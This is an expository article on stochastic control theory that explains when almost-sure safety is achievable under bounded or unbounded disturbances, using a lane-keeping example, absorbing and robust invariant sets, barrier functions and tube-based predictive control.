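# Whether almost-sure safety is achievable under stochastic disturbances

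## What it means to be safe with probability one

Control engineers call a controlled system safe if its state never leaves a set of acceptable states. For example, a car has to stay in its lane, and a power converter has to keep its voltage and current within certain ranges. Random disturbances such as gusts, uneven ground and sensor errors push the state while a controller steers it back. The system is *almost surely safe* if the state stays in the acceptable set forever with probability one. Whether a controller can achieve this depends on how large the disturbances can be, how strongly the controller can act, and how long the system has to stay safe.

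If the disturbances are bounded and the controller is strong enough to offset the largest one, it can often keep the system safe forever. If they are unbounded, as in the common Gaussian (bell-curve) model, it usually can't. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, explain that the tail of the distribution eventually produces a sample big enough to push the system out of a bounded safe set in a single step. The probability of this may be tiny over a fixed time, but it is one over unlimited time. Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, write that infinite-horizon safety requires bounded disturbances. This is true of the systems they study, which are linear with noise added at every step, but not of every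 system, because noise can shrink to zero at the edge of the safe set, and some systems have a state that they cannot leave once they reach it.

### A running example

The *state* x(k) is the list of numbers that describes the system at step k. At each step the controller applies an input u(k), a random disturbance w(k) acts, and the system moves to the new state x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)). A *policy* is the rule that chooses u(k) from what the controller has observed so far. It cannot use w(k), which affects only the next state. This restriction matters because a controller that knew each disturbance in advance could often cancel it, and Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025) include it explicitly in their model in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*. Many policies need only the current state. Lavaei, Soudjani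 and colleagues (2021) call these Markov policies in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. The *safe set* S is the set of states that the system must never leave. The *exit time* τ is the first step k at which x(k) lies outside S, with τ = ∞ if that never happens.

Take a vehicle whose sideways distance from the middle of its lane is x, in units that put the lane markings at −1 and 1. It moves according to

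x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k),

with ten steps a second, and it is safe while |x| is at most 1. The disturbance is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, independent from one step to the next. The policy is u = −x, which aims for the middle of the lane every time. Substituting it gives x(k+1) = w(k), so the past drops out and the next position is simply the latest disturbance. The vehicle leaves the lane on a given step exactly when |w(k)| exceeds 1, a deviation of more than five standard deviations. For a Gaussian,

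P(|w(k)| > 1) = 2(1 − Φ(5)) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁷,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. That comes to about one step in 1.7 million.

No other policy does better. Every policy chooses an aiming point c = x + u, and the noise then moves the vehicle to c + w. The bell curve for the vehicle's new position peaks at c, so the vehicle is most likely to stay between the lane markings when c is halfway between them. Aiming at 0.2 instead of 0 raises the failure probability to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 55 times as high. The controller in this example has exact measurements and unlimited strength, so the remaining risk comes entirely from the noise.

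Real controllers have limited inputs, which can rule out safety even when the noise is bounded. Suppose the disturbance can take any value between −0.3 and 0.3, but the input must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. A run of strong pushes to one side then moves the vehicle steadily outwards, whatever the controller does. Such a run has positive probability, so given unlimited time one will eventually occur. If the two limits were swapped, the controller could cancel every disturbance and this problem would not arise.

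### Possible events with probability zero

The *support* of a disturbance is the smallest closed set that contains it with probability one. A disturbance uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 has that interval as its support. The support of a Gaussian disturbance is the whole real line, since every interval has positive probability, however far it is from the mean. A disturbance is *bounded* if its support is bounded, and *unbounded* if it exceeds any given size with positive probability.

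Two disturbances with different supports can be very hard to tell apart from data. Suppose the Gaussian in the running example is truncated at ±0.9, or 4.5 standard deviations. An hour of driving gives 36,000 samples of the original noise, and there is about a 78% chance that none of them falls beyond the cut-off. Yet under the policy u = −x, the vehicle never leaves its lane with the truncated noise but eventually leaves it with the original noise.

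The support also contains values that have probability zero. Under a continuous distribution, probability is area under a curve, and a single point has no width and so no area. Each draw still produces some exact value, so a possible outcome can have probability zero. This leads to two notions of safety. A system is *surely* safe if it stays in the safe set on every possible run, meaning every sequence of disturbances from the support. It is *almost surely* safe if it stays there with probability one.

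The running example needs only a small change to separate the two. Let the noise be uniform on the closed interval from −1 to 1, keep the policy u = −x, and make the requirement strict: |x| must be *less* than 1. Since the next state equals the disturbance, a disturbance of exactly 1 would put the vehicle on the marking and break the rule. The value 1 belongs to the support, so the vehicle isn't surely safe. But the probability of hitting exactly 1 or −1 on a given step is zero, and the probability of doing so on any of infinitely many steps is at most a sum of zeros, which is still zero. The vehicle is almost surely safe forever. ("Almost surely" here does not mean "very probably". A system that is safe with probability 0.999999 is not almost surely safe.)

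Under the earlier requirement that |x| be at most 1, almost-sure safety and sure safety are the same. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) uses the general argument for this in one of its proofs. Suppose some disturbance in the support carried the state out of a closed safe set, one that includes its own boundary. The region outside a closed set is open, so if the dynamics and the policy are continuous, every disturbance close enough to that one would also carry the state out. By the definition of the support, those nearby disturbances together have positive probability, so failure would too. The same reasoning works for a sequence of disturbances, because a system that fails always does so at some finite step. Under these conditions, a designer can treat "almost surely" as "surely", provided that the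 model has the correct support.

### Four guarantees and three horizons

Sure and almost-sure safety are the two strictest guarantees that a designer can ask for. A weaker one caps the failure probability at some number ε between 0 and 1, and the weakest asks only that safety have positive probability. Each makes sense for a single step, for N steps, or forever. In terms of the exit time, for a system that starts inside the safe set:

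| Guarantee | One step | N steps | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | τ > 1 on every possible run | τ > N on every possible run | τ = ∞ on every possible run |
| Almost sure | P(τ > 1) = 1 | P(τ > N) = 1 | P(τ = ∞) = 1 |
| Failure probability at most ε | P(τ ≤ 1) ≤ ε | P(τ ≤ N) ≤ ε | P(τ < ∞) ≤ ε |
| Positive probability of safety | P(τ > 1) > 0 | P(τ > N) > 0 | P(τ = ∞) > 0 |

The demands get weaker down the table and stronger to the right. The running example with Gaussian noise fails the first two rows in every column because even a single step can be unsafe, with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. In the third row, it meets the one-step guarantee for any ε at or above that probability. The smallest ε it can meet is about 2% for an hour of driving, and it can't meet any ε forever. It stays safe with positive probability over any finite number of steps, but not forever. With the noise truncated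 at ±0.9, the same vehicle under the same policy satisfies every entry in the table.

Teuwen and colleagues call P(τ ≤ N) the N-step exit probability, and the goal in most work on unbounded noise is to keep it small.

Between the second row and the third is a guarantee that computer scientists who study games call *limit-sure*. A goal is limit-sure if, for every ε above zero, some policy achieves it with probability greater than 1 − ε. The policy may change with ε, so no single policy need reach probability one. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two robots have to get past a guarded door. The guard can scan one robot per round. A robot gets through if it crosses alone and unscanned, but if both try at once they jam in the doorway and break. The robots cannot coordinate their random choices. If each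 crosses with probability ε in every round, a round ends in success with probability ε(1 − ε) and in breakage with probability ε², and otherwise they try again. The overall chance of success is therefore 1 − ε, which can be made as close to one as desired by choosing a smaller ε, though the robots then need more rounds on average. Safety requires maintaining a condition rather than reaching a goal, and for safety in the same finite games the paper proves that limit-sure and almost-sure are equivalent. The running example is not limit-sure even for one step, since no policy brings the probability of violation below 5.7 × 10⁻⁷.

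In the "forever" column, the weakest entry is nearly as hard to satisfy as the strongest. Wu and colleagues consider a closed and bounded safe set, continuous dynamics, and independent disturbances with a closed and bounded support. They prove that some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, meaning a set in which the system stays for every disturbance in the support. If such a set exists, any starting state in it is safe forever. To prove the converse, let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from x. Under these assumptions, V reaches a positive maximum m somewhere in the safe set. At a state where V equals m, this value is the average of V over the possible next states, counting unsafe ones as zero. Since none of the values being averaged can exceed m, the next state must also have V equal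 to m with probability one. The system therefore stays forever, with probability one, in the set of states where V equals m. This set lies inside the safe set, so m must be one. The argument about closed sets then shows that the system stays there for every disturbance in the support, which makes the set robust invariant.

This concerns whether some good starting state exists. From a particular starting state, the probability of staying safe forever can still be strictly between zero and one.

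### What certainty is worth to a designer

If each event in a sequence has probability one, then the probability that they all happen is also one, even if the sequence is infinite. A system that starts in a set of safe states therefore stays safe forever with probability one if, from every state in the set, the next state is also in the set with probability one. This condition on each step does not get stricter as the time horizon grows.

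Smaller guarantees need a risk budget. Teuwen and colleagues use a standard rule for dividing it: to keep the failure probability over N steps at or below ε, it suffices to keep the failure probability of each step at or below

δ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N).

For a 1% risk over an hour of the running example, N is 36,000 and the per-step allowance δ is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. The best possible policy has a one-step failure probability of twice that, so no policy can meet the target. For the same risk over a day, δ falls to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, and it approaches zero as N grows. With several obstacles, the designer must divide the allowance further. Teuwen and colleagues give each of d obstacles a share of δ/d, and concede that this may be more cautious than necessary. Setting ε = 0 gives the strictest allowance, δ = 0, for every N.

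Guaranteeing safety with probability one also requires less statistical knowledge. Wu and colleagues point out that a designer can compute a robust invariant set from the dynamics and the support of the disturbance, without knowing how probable the different disturbances are.

The price is caution. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) objects that infinite-horizon guarantees under bounded noise miss differences in the level of risk, since an extremely improbable disturbance counts for as much as an everyday one. A test system from Wu and colleagues gives an idea of how much this can matter. Its state has six coordinates, each of which follows

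xᵢ(k+1) = 0.5xᵢ(k) + 1.2d(k)xᵢ(k)².

The safe set is the ball of radius 1, and the disturbance d can be anything from −1 to 1 but has a standard deviation of only 0.02. If one coordinate starts at 0.6 and the rest at zero, that coordinate nearly always drops to about 0.3 and keeps shrinking. But two disturbances in a row close to 1, each nearly fifty standard deviations in size, would take it to about 0.73 and then just past 1, so this start is not almost surely safe. Safety is certain only from states with no coordinate larger than 5/12 in absolute value, and these fill 6.5% of the ball. When Wu and colleagues required only a probability of at least 0.5 of staying safe forever, they could certify 72.5% of the ball from samples of the noise.

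## Why unbounded noise makes eventual failure certain

The vehicle in the running example eventually leaves its lane because no policy can bring its one-step failure probability below 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. This argument generalizes to many other systems with unbounded noise, but not all.

### A bound on survival

Suppose that, from every safe state and under every policy, the system leaves the safe set within m steps with probability at least δ, where δ is above zero. Divide time into blocks of m steps. The system gets through the first block with probability at most 1 − δ. If it does, it begins the second block in some safe state. By then the controller may have learned a lot about the past, but it knows nothing about the disturbances to come, so the chance of getting through the second block is again at most 1 − δ. Since n steps contain ⌊n/m⌋ complete blocks (n/m rounded down), multiplying the chances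 gives

P(τ > n) ≤ (1 − δ)^⌊n/m⌋.

The right-hand side tends to zero as n grows. A system that stays safe forever also stays safe for the first n steps, for every n, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero. Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014) prove this in *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* for policies that can use the whole history and choose inputs at random.

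In the running example, m is 1 and δ is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. The vehicle has at most a 61% chance of driving continuously for a day without failing, and at most a 3% chance of doing so for a week, whatever the policy.

The argument also works for non-Gaussian noise. Suppose the safe set is bounded and the disturbance is unbounded, adds to the state, and has the same distribution at every step. Let d be the greatest distance between two safe states. For some r, the disturbance has size at most r with positive probability p. Because it is unbounded, it also has size greater than r + d with some positive probability q. Whatever the controller does, the disturbances that would keep the system safe all lie within d of one another, so they can't include both one of size at most r and one larger than r + d. The system therefore fails on each step with probability at least the smaller of p and q, which can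 serve as δ.

Failure sometimes takes more than one step. The previous section described a vehicle whose input is limited to ±0.2 while the disturbance ranges over ±0.3. From the middle of the lane, no single disturbance can push it out. But if the disturbance is uniform, one in twelve exceeds 0.25 towards a given side, and each of these moves the vehicle at least 0.05 that way whatever the controller does. Twenty-one of them in a row towards the nearer marking take the vehicle out of the lane, so the bound holds with m = 21 and δ = 12⁻²¹, or about 2 × 10⁻²³. This proves that the vehicle will eventually fail, but gives almost no information about when.

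The same δ must apply to every safe state at every time, because the system may survive forever if the risk shrinks quickly enough. For example, if the probability of failing on step k, given survival until then, is 1/(k+1)², the probability of surviving forever is one half.

### Absorbing sets

A δ that works for every state can be hard to find. Tkachev and Abate (2014), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, give a condition on the safe set instead. A set of states is *absorbing* if, from every state in it, the next state is also in it with probability one, so a system that enters the set almost surely stays there forever.

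Their theorem applies to a system under a fixed policy, as long as the system is a *Markov process*, meaning that the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state. If the process is weakly continuous and the safe set is compact, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state exactly when the safe set has no absorbing subset. (The empty set doesn't count.)

When the state consists of finitely many numbers, a set is *compact* if it is bounded and closed (it contains all its boundary points). *Weakly continuous* means that the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state varies continuously with the present state, so nearby states have similar distributions over the next state. This holds whenever the dynamics and the policy are continuous, whatever the distribution of the noise.

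The theorem lists five equivalent conditions. Two of them are stated with an operator T. Given a function f of the state, Tf is the expected value of f at the next step, counting unsafe next states as zero. Outside the safe set, Tf is zero. Starting with the function that equals 1 on the safe set and 0 elsewhere, n applications of T produce the probability of surviving n steps. The conditions are:

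1. For some finite m, the highest probability of surviving m steps, over all starting states, is below one.
2. For some finite n, applying T n times shrinks every bounded function by at least a fixed factor.
3. The only bounded function u that satisfies u = Tu is zero.
4. The probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state.
5. The safe set has no absorbing subset.

Condition 1 is the assumption behind the survival bound, with δ equal to the gap below one. It implies condition 2 because T can't enlarge a function, and the risk of exit shrinks it. A nonzero function can't both shrink under T and stay unchanged, so condition 3 follows. The probability of staying safe forever satisfies u = Tu, so condition 3 makes it zero everywhere. There can then be no absorbing subset, since a system that started in one would stay safe forever.

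Proving that condition 5 implies condition 1 takes more work and uses compactness and continuity. Let Sₙ be the set of states from which the system survives n steps with probability one. These sets are nested, since surviving n + 1 steps includes surviving n. Suppose condition 1 fails. Then for every n, some starting states have n-step survival probabilities as close to one as desired. Weak continuity makes this probability upper semicontinuous, meaning its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby. Such a function reaches its maximum on a compact set, so some state survives n steps with probability one. Every Sₙ is therefore nonempty, and each is also compact. Nested nonempty compact sets have a point in common. From any common point, the next state lies in each Sₙ with probability one, and hence in all of them. The common points therefore form an absorbing subset, which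 contradicts condition 5. Wu and colleagues use the same semicontinuity to prove their equivalence with robust invariant sets.

In *Stability and attractivity of absorbing sets for discrete-time Markov processes*, Tkachev and Abate prove, under the same assumptions, that if the safe set has no absorbing subset, the system also has zero probability of staying in the safe set from some later time onwards. A vehicle put back in its lane after each failure would keep leaving it forever. When there is an absorbing subset, almost every run that stays safe forever converges to the largest such subset.

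### When the controller can choose

In a controlled system, whether the state stays in a set can depend on the inputs. Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues call a set *strongly absorbing* if the system stays in it under every input, and *weakly absorbing* if each state in it has some input that keeps the system there with probability one. Choosing inputs at random doesn't help, because if a randomized rule keeps the system in a set with probability one, a deterministic rule can too.

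Their theorem assumes that the safe set and the set of inputs are compact, and that the distribution of the next state varies continuously with both state and input. Under these assumptions, some policy has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some state if and only if the safe set has a weakly absorbing subset. If it has no such subset, that probability is zero from every state under every policy, and the geometric bound applies. The running example places no limit on its input, but aiming outside the lane never helps, so limiting the input to ±2 doesn't change the best achievable probability.

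The nested sets also give a way to check for a weakly absorbing subset. Let Sₙ now be the set of states from which some policy guarantees n safe steps. For the vehicle with inputs up to 0.2 and disturbances up to 0.3, a policy that guarantees landing between −a and a has to aim within a − 0.3 of the middle, which is possible from up to a − 0.1 away. Each set is therefore 0.1 narrower on each side than the one before. S₁ runs from −0.9 to 0.9, and S₈ from −0.2 to 0.2. The disturbance spreads the vehicle over a width of 0.6, so no policy can guarantee landing in S₈, which is only 0.4 wide. S₉ is empty, and no policy can guarantee nine safe steps from anywhere in the lane. In general, such a calculation may never finish, because the sets can keep shrinking without ever becoming empty. Tkachev and Abate note that there is no known general automatic procedure for computing absorbing sets exactly.

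If there is no limit on the inputs or the safe states, failure can be certain without any geometric bound. Tkachev and colleagues give an example whose states are the whole numbers from 0 upwards, with 1 as the only unsafe state. From 0 the controller can jump to any positive number, after which the state counts down by one at each step. The controller can guarantee any finite number of safe steps by jumping far enough, but the countdown always reaches 1.

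Unbounded noise rules out safe policies in some systems but not all, and it does not always make failure certain. Both depend on the shape of the safe set and on how the noise enters the system.

### Safe sets that extend to infinity

Suppose a vehicle has to stay at a positive distance x from a wall, with no limit on how far away it can go. It moves away by 0.1 per step on average, with the same Gaussian noise as before:

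x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1 + w(k).

The function g(x) = e^(−5x), capped at 1, can be used to bound the probability that the vehicle ever reaches the wall. It is close to zero far from the wall and equals 1 at the wall. With the factor 5, the outward drift and the noise balance exactly, so the expected next value of e^(−5x) equals its present value. With the cap, the expected next value of g is never above its present value. Tkachev and Abate use Doob's inequality for such functions. Here, the inequality implies that g ever reaches 1 with probability at most g(x). From x = 1, the vehicle therefore has at most a 0.7% chance of ever hitting the wall.

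A single disturbance below −1.1 on the first step would carry the vehicle into the wall. A large enough disturbance can do this from any distance, so the vehicle is never almost surely safe, though its survival probability approaches one as the starting distance grows. Without the outward drift, failure would be certain, because a random walk whose steps average zero eventually swings arbitrarily far in both directions.

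If the controller can choose the outward speed, it can reduce the failure probability further. At an average speed of b per step, the same calculation bounds the failure probability from x = 1 by e^(−50b). For any ε > 0, a fast enough policy brings the failure probability below ε, but no policy brings it to zero. Safety here is limit-sure but not almost sure, a combination that Brice and colleagues rule out for finite games.

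According to *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025), earlier work on controllers for discrete-time systems concentrates on bounded safe regions and leaves unbounded ones largely unexplored.

### Noise that vanishes inside the safe set

Noise can also depend on the state. Tkachev and Abate study the family

x(k+1) = α + μx(k) + (β + σx(k))ξ(k),

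where ξ(k) is a standard Gaussian variable and the other Greek letters are constants. If σ is zero and β is not, the noise is purely additive and no compact set has an absorbing subset. If σ is not zero, the noise disappears at the single point −β/σ. From any other point, the next state could be anywhere on the line. A compact safe set therefore has an absorbing subset only if it contains this point and the system stays there once it arrives.

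In the lane example, suppose the disturbance is proportional to the distance from the middle, so that w(k) = 0.2x(k)ξ(k). The policy u = −x then gives x(k+1) = 0.2x(k)ξ(k). A vehicle that starts exactly in the middle stays there forever. From anywhere else in the lane, a single extreme value of ξ could push it out, but this becomes less likely as the vehicle approaches the middle.

The mean of x(k)² is multiplied by 0.04 at each step. By Markov's inequality, the probability that |x(k)| exceeds 1 is at most this mean, which is 0.04ᵏx(0)². Summing over all future steps bounds the total failure probability by x(0)²/24. This bound is about 1% when starting halfway to the marking and 4% when starting at the marking. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses this kind of argument to show that the failure probability over an infinite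 horizon can be limited even when the noise is unbounded, and adds that a similar argument works for additive noise whose variance decays over time.

Tkachev and Abate find the exact threshold for noise of this kind. If a general factor σ replaces 0.2, the logarithm of |x| changes at each step by log|σξ|, independently of the past. If the mean of this change is negative, almost every run converges to the middle, and a vehicle that starts close enough to the middle has a survival probability close to one. If the mean is zero or positive, failure is certain from every start except the exact middle. The threshold is at σ ≈ 1.89. For σ between 1 and 1.89, the mean of x² grows at every step because of rare but very large excursions, even though almost every run still shrinks to zero.

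An absorbing subset therefore guarantees survival only if the system starts inside it. Tkachev and Abate call an absorbing set *stable* if the probability of staying in some compact region around it approaches one as the starting point approaches the set. In the lane example, the middle is stable below the threshold and unstable above it.

Exact survival probabilities usually cannot be computed. Tkachev and Abate also examine a nonlinear system with two coordinates, both of which must stay between −0.6 and 0.6, and whose noise vanishes only at the origin. They apply Doob's inequality to the squared distance from the origin and find that a system starting at a distance r below 0.5 survives with probability at least 1 − 4r², or 96% at r = 0.1. A more detailed calculation over the whole square took their computer 24 hours and still left a possible error of 0.232.

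The lane example with proportional noise also shows why the theorem needs a compact safe set and continuous dynamics. If the exact middle is declared unsafe, the safe set is no longer compact. It has no absorbing subset, but survival is still likely from nearby, because a vehicle that starts off-center almost surely never lands exactly in the middle. If the middle is instead safe but a vehicle there jumps to x = 2, the safe set is compact and has no absorbing subset, but the dynamics are no longer continuous. Survival from nearby is as likely as before. An arbitrarily small change to the noise model can also remove absorbing sets.

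### Noise in a harmless direction

Unbounded noise may affect only something that doesn't matter for safety. For example, suppose the vehicle also has a position y along the road, and Gaussian noise acts on y while the sideways disturbance stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The safe set is the whole lane, with |x| at most 1 and y unrestricted. Under the policy u = −x, the next sideways position always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the vehicle is surely safe forever, even though the disturbance as a whole is unbounded.

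Tkachev and Abate give a test that covers this case. If the next state has a probability density, a set is absorbing exactly when, from every state in it, all next states with positive density lie in the set, except for a collection of total size zero. In the two-coordinate example, the next states with positive density form a strip half as wide as the lane. The size of the disturbance affects the result only by changing where the system can go.

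The harmless direction can also be one side of a single coordinate. Tkachev and colleagues model the energy storage of a small town supplied by a wind farm and a power plant. Leaving out storage losses, the stored energy changes according to

x(k+1) = min(M, x(k) + plant output + wind output − demand),

where M is the capacity of the store. Suppose that the store has to stay above some minimum level, that demand has an upper limit, and that the plant can always cover it. Wind output can then be unbounded without causing a failure, since a very windy hour only fills the store to M. Here the safe set is compact and almost-sure safety is achievable. If demand were unbounded instead, and the plant and the wind farm could deliver only a limited amount in each step, sooner or later one step's demand would drain the store below its minimum.

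## Hard guarantees when disturbances are bounded

A designer who knows a bound on the disturbance can guarantee safety without using probabilities by finding a robust invariant set of safe states. When the controller can choose its inputs, each state in this set has a single input that keeps the system in the set for every disturbance within the bound. The disturbances don't have to be independent. Fochesato and colleagues note that the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses them, so it also covers a gust that pushes the same way for a whole minute.

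### Finding the largest robust invariant set

The standard procedure starts with the whole safe set and repeatedly discards states. Let R₀ be the safe set S, and let Rₖ₊₁ contain each state x in Rₖ for which some allowed input u satisfies

f(x, u, w) ∈ Rₖ for every disturbance w within the bound.

Rₖ contains the states from which the controller can guarantee k safe steps. The procedure stops when a round discards nothing, and the remaining set is then robust invariant. If some states remain, they form the largest robust invariant set in S, because every state in a robust invariant set has an input that keeps the system in that set, so no round discards that state. If no states remain, S contains no robust invariant set.

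This approach to control dates from the early 1970s. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) looked for feedback policies that keep a system in a specified region despite disturbances to both its motion and its measurements. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* treats the same kind of problem over unlimited time.

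The previous section went through these rounds for a vehicle with disturbances up to 0.3 and inputs up to 0.2. More generally, let the disturbance take any value between −W and W, and the input any value between −U and U. By the same reasoning, the controller can guarantee landing between −c and c from up to c − W + U away from the middle, as long as c is at least W. The procedure starts with c = 1, and the outcome depends on W and U:

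- If W is greater than 1, no aiming point is safe and the first round discards every state.
- If W is at most 1 and U is at least W, the first round discards nothing, so the whole lane is robust invariant.
- If W is at most 1 but U is less than W, each round removes a strip of width W − U from each side. Once c falls below W, the next round discards everything that is left.

A robust invariant set therefore exists exactly when W ≤ 1 and U ≥ W. The change at the threshold is abrupt. With W = 0.3 and U = 0.3, the controller can keep the vehicle safe forever from anywhere in the lane. With U = 0.29, it can guarantee at most 71 safe steps from the middle, or about seven seconds.

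Below the threshold, failure is certain in the long run even though the noise is bounded. This follows from the theorem on weakly absorbing sets in the previous section or, for a fixed continuous policy, from the equivalence that Wu and colleagues proved.

Even when failure is certain eventually, it can take a long time. For example, with W = 0.3, U = 0.2, uniform noise and a controller that steers towards the middle as hard as its limit allows, an exponential function bounds the risk, as it did for the vehicle near the wall. Each time the vehicle strays more than 0.2 from the middle, it is at first at most 0.3 away, and its chance of reaching the marking before coming back within 0.2 is at most about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Over a day of continuous driving, the failure probability is at most about 0.2%, compared with at least 39% with the original Gaussian noise and unlimited steering.

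Measurement errors reduce the size of the disturbances the vehicle can safely tolerate. If the input is unlimited and the controller relies on a position sensor that can be wrong by up to V, the vehicle can land up to W + V from the middle. It stays safe if W + V is at most 1.

### When the procedure doesn't stop

With finitely many states, the procedure always stops, since every round but the last discards at least one. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2021), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, study a procedure that includes this one as a special case, and their bound on its running time grows with the square of the number of states. The computation quickly becomes impractical as the number of coordinates grows, because a grid with 100 cells per coordinate has 10,000 cells for two coordinates and a trillion for six.

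With continuous states, the exact answer can take infinitely many rounds, as *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) points out. Suppose the vehicle's distance from the middle doubles at every step unless the controller acts:

x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) + w(k),

with inputs up to 0.5 and disturbances up to 0.2. A set that reaches c on each side now shrinks to (c + 0.3)/2 in each round. The successive values are 1, 0.65, 0.475, 0.3875 and so on, which approach 0.3 but never get there.

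Stopping early gives a set that is slightly too large and includes unsafe states. If the vehicle starts at 0.31, the worst disturbances double its excess over 0.3 at every step, whatever the controller does, and it can be out of its lane after seven steps. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) calls such intermediate sets "not very useful" for control because they are not robust invariant.

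One remedy is to start with a small set already known to be robust invariant and expand it. In the doubling example, the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is such a set. The controller can guarantee reaching it in one step from anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25, so this larger interval is also robust invariant. Further rounds extend the interval to ±0.275 and then ±0.2875, and the designer can stop after any round.

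Another remedy keeps the original direction but imposes a slightly stricter requirement in each round. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) describes a version for linear systems that stops after finitely many rounds. If the vehicle must land in a copy of the current set shrunk by 10%, the values become 1, 0.6, 0.42, 0.339, 0.303 and 0.286. At 0.286 the controller can keep the vehicle in the set for every disturbance, so the procedure can stop with an interval 95% as wide as the exact one. The paper also gives a method for finding a robust invariant set that may extend slightly beyond the safe set, by a distance the designer chooses.

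For nonlinear systems, *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) divides the safe set into boxes and splits them only down to a chosen size, so the number of boxes is finite and the calculation ends. If some set is invariant with a certain margin, the result is not empty. A lane with U exactly equal to W has no such margin, so a method of this kind could return an empty set for it.

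Treating each grid cell as a single state does not solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues do this for continuous systems with a smooth noise density, and bound the resulting error in the safety probability. To guarantee a probability p over a fixed number of steps, their method needs a grid spacing smaller than a constant times 1 − p, which shrinks to zero as p approaches one.

### Robust barrier functions

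A designer can also describe a robust invariant set by a formula and avoid the grid. A *robust control barrier function* b is nonnegative on some set inside S and negative outside that set. From every state x where b is nonnegative, some input must ensure that

b(next state) ≥ (1 − β)b(x)

for every disturbance within the bound, where β is a constant between 0 and 1. The value of b can then lose at most a fraction β per step, so it never becomes negative and the system never leaves the set.

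Finding such a function is hard in general. Fochesato and colleagues make it manageable for linear systems with added noise by considering only controllers that are linear in the state and functions of the form b(x) = 1 − xᵀΩ⁻¹x, where Ω is a matrix to be chosen. The set where b is nonnegative is an ellipsoid. They replace the requirement on all states and disturbances with a single matrix inequality that implies it. One convex optimization then finds both the controller and the largest ellipsoid that satisfies the inequality.

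The ellipsoid can be much smaller than the safe set. If each coordinate has to stay between −1 and 1, the largest ellipsoid that fits is a ball, which fills 79% of the safe set in two dimensions and 8% in six. More flexible functions can describe larger sets, but they generally make the optimization nonconvex. The basic version also assumes unlimited inputs and treats limits as an extension. A designer who leaves out the limits can get a guarantee that fails on the real system, as it would for a vehicle with U less than W.

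Engineers often use a barrier function as a *safety filter* around an existing controller. The filter passes on the controller's input if that input satisfies the barrier condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest input that does. In the lane example with W = 0.5 and β = 1, the filter must keep the aiming point within 0.5 of the middle. If the vehicle is at 0.4 and the controller outputs 0.3, the filter reduces the input to 0.1. Teuwen and colleagues consider robust barrier functions suitable when the disturbance's support is compact and the designer can estimate it tightly. A loose estimate makes the functions too conservative.

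### Planning inside a tube

*Model predictive control* plans several steps ahead, applies the first input, and then plans again from the new state. The tube-based version plans as though there were no disturbances, but leaves enough room around the plan for the real system to deviate. The real state never leaves this region around the plan, which is called the *tube*.

In the lane example, let z be the planned position, v the planned input and e = x − z the deviation. The controller applies u = v − ge, where g is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly it corrects deviations. The planned position moves by v, so the deviation follows

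e(k+1) = (1 − g)e(k) + w(k).

If the deviation starts within W/g, it stays within W/g for every sequence of disturbances. The correction needs an input of up to g × W/g = W. To keep the real vehicle safe, the plan therefore has to satisfy

|z| ≤ 1 − W/g and |v| ≤ U − W.

With full correction (g = 1), such a plan exists exactly when W ≤ 1 and U ≥ W, the same condition as before. Weaker correction widens the tube. For W = 0.3, planned positions can be up to 0.7 from the middle when g = 1, but only up to 0.4 when g = 0.5. Weaker correction also doesn't reduce the worst-case input needed for correction, which is still W.

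The guarantee holds forever only if the controller can always find another plan. One way to ensure this is to require every plan to end at a position where the vehicle could remain at rest (v = 0). At the next step, the rest of the old plan followed by one step at rest is then a valid plan, which the controller can use if it doesn't find a better one.

### Certifying more states from samples

A robust invariant set leaves out every state from which some sequence of disturbances could cause failure, however improbable the sequence. Wu and colleagues extend the guarantee to some of these states by bounding the probability that the system safely reaches a robust invariant set, where it stays safe forever. They assume that the policy is fixed and that the dynamics and the support of the noise are known, but they don't assume that the noise distribution is known.

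Their procedure first uses a barrier function to compute a robust invariant set. It then looks for a second function h that is zero or negative outside the safe set. From every safe state outside the robust invariant set, h has to grow by at least a factor γ > 1 in one step, for every disturbance in a random sample. As long as this growth continues, h stays positive and the system stays safe. But h has some maximum H on the safe states outside the robust invariant set. A system that starts with h at least β, where β is now a positive threshold, must therefore reach the robust invariant set within

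K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1

steps. A new disturbance might break the growth condition, even though every sampled one satisfied it. A result from statistics limits the probability of this to ε if the sample size M satisfies

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + m + 1),

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in h and η is the accepted chance that the sample is misleading. The system then stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. The exponent counts only the steps needed to reach the robust invariant set, so the bound doesn't get worse afterwards.

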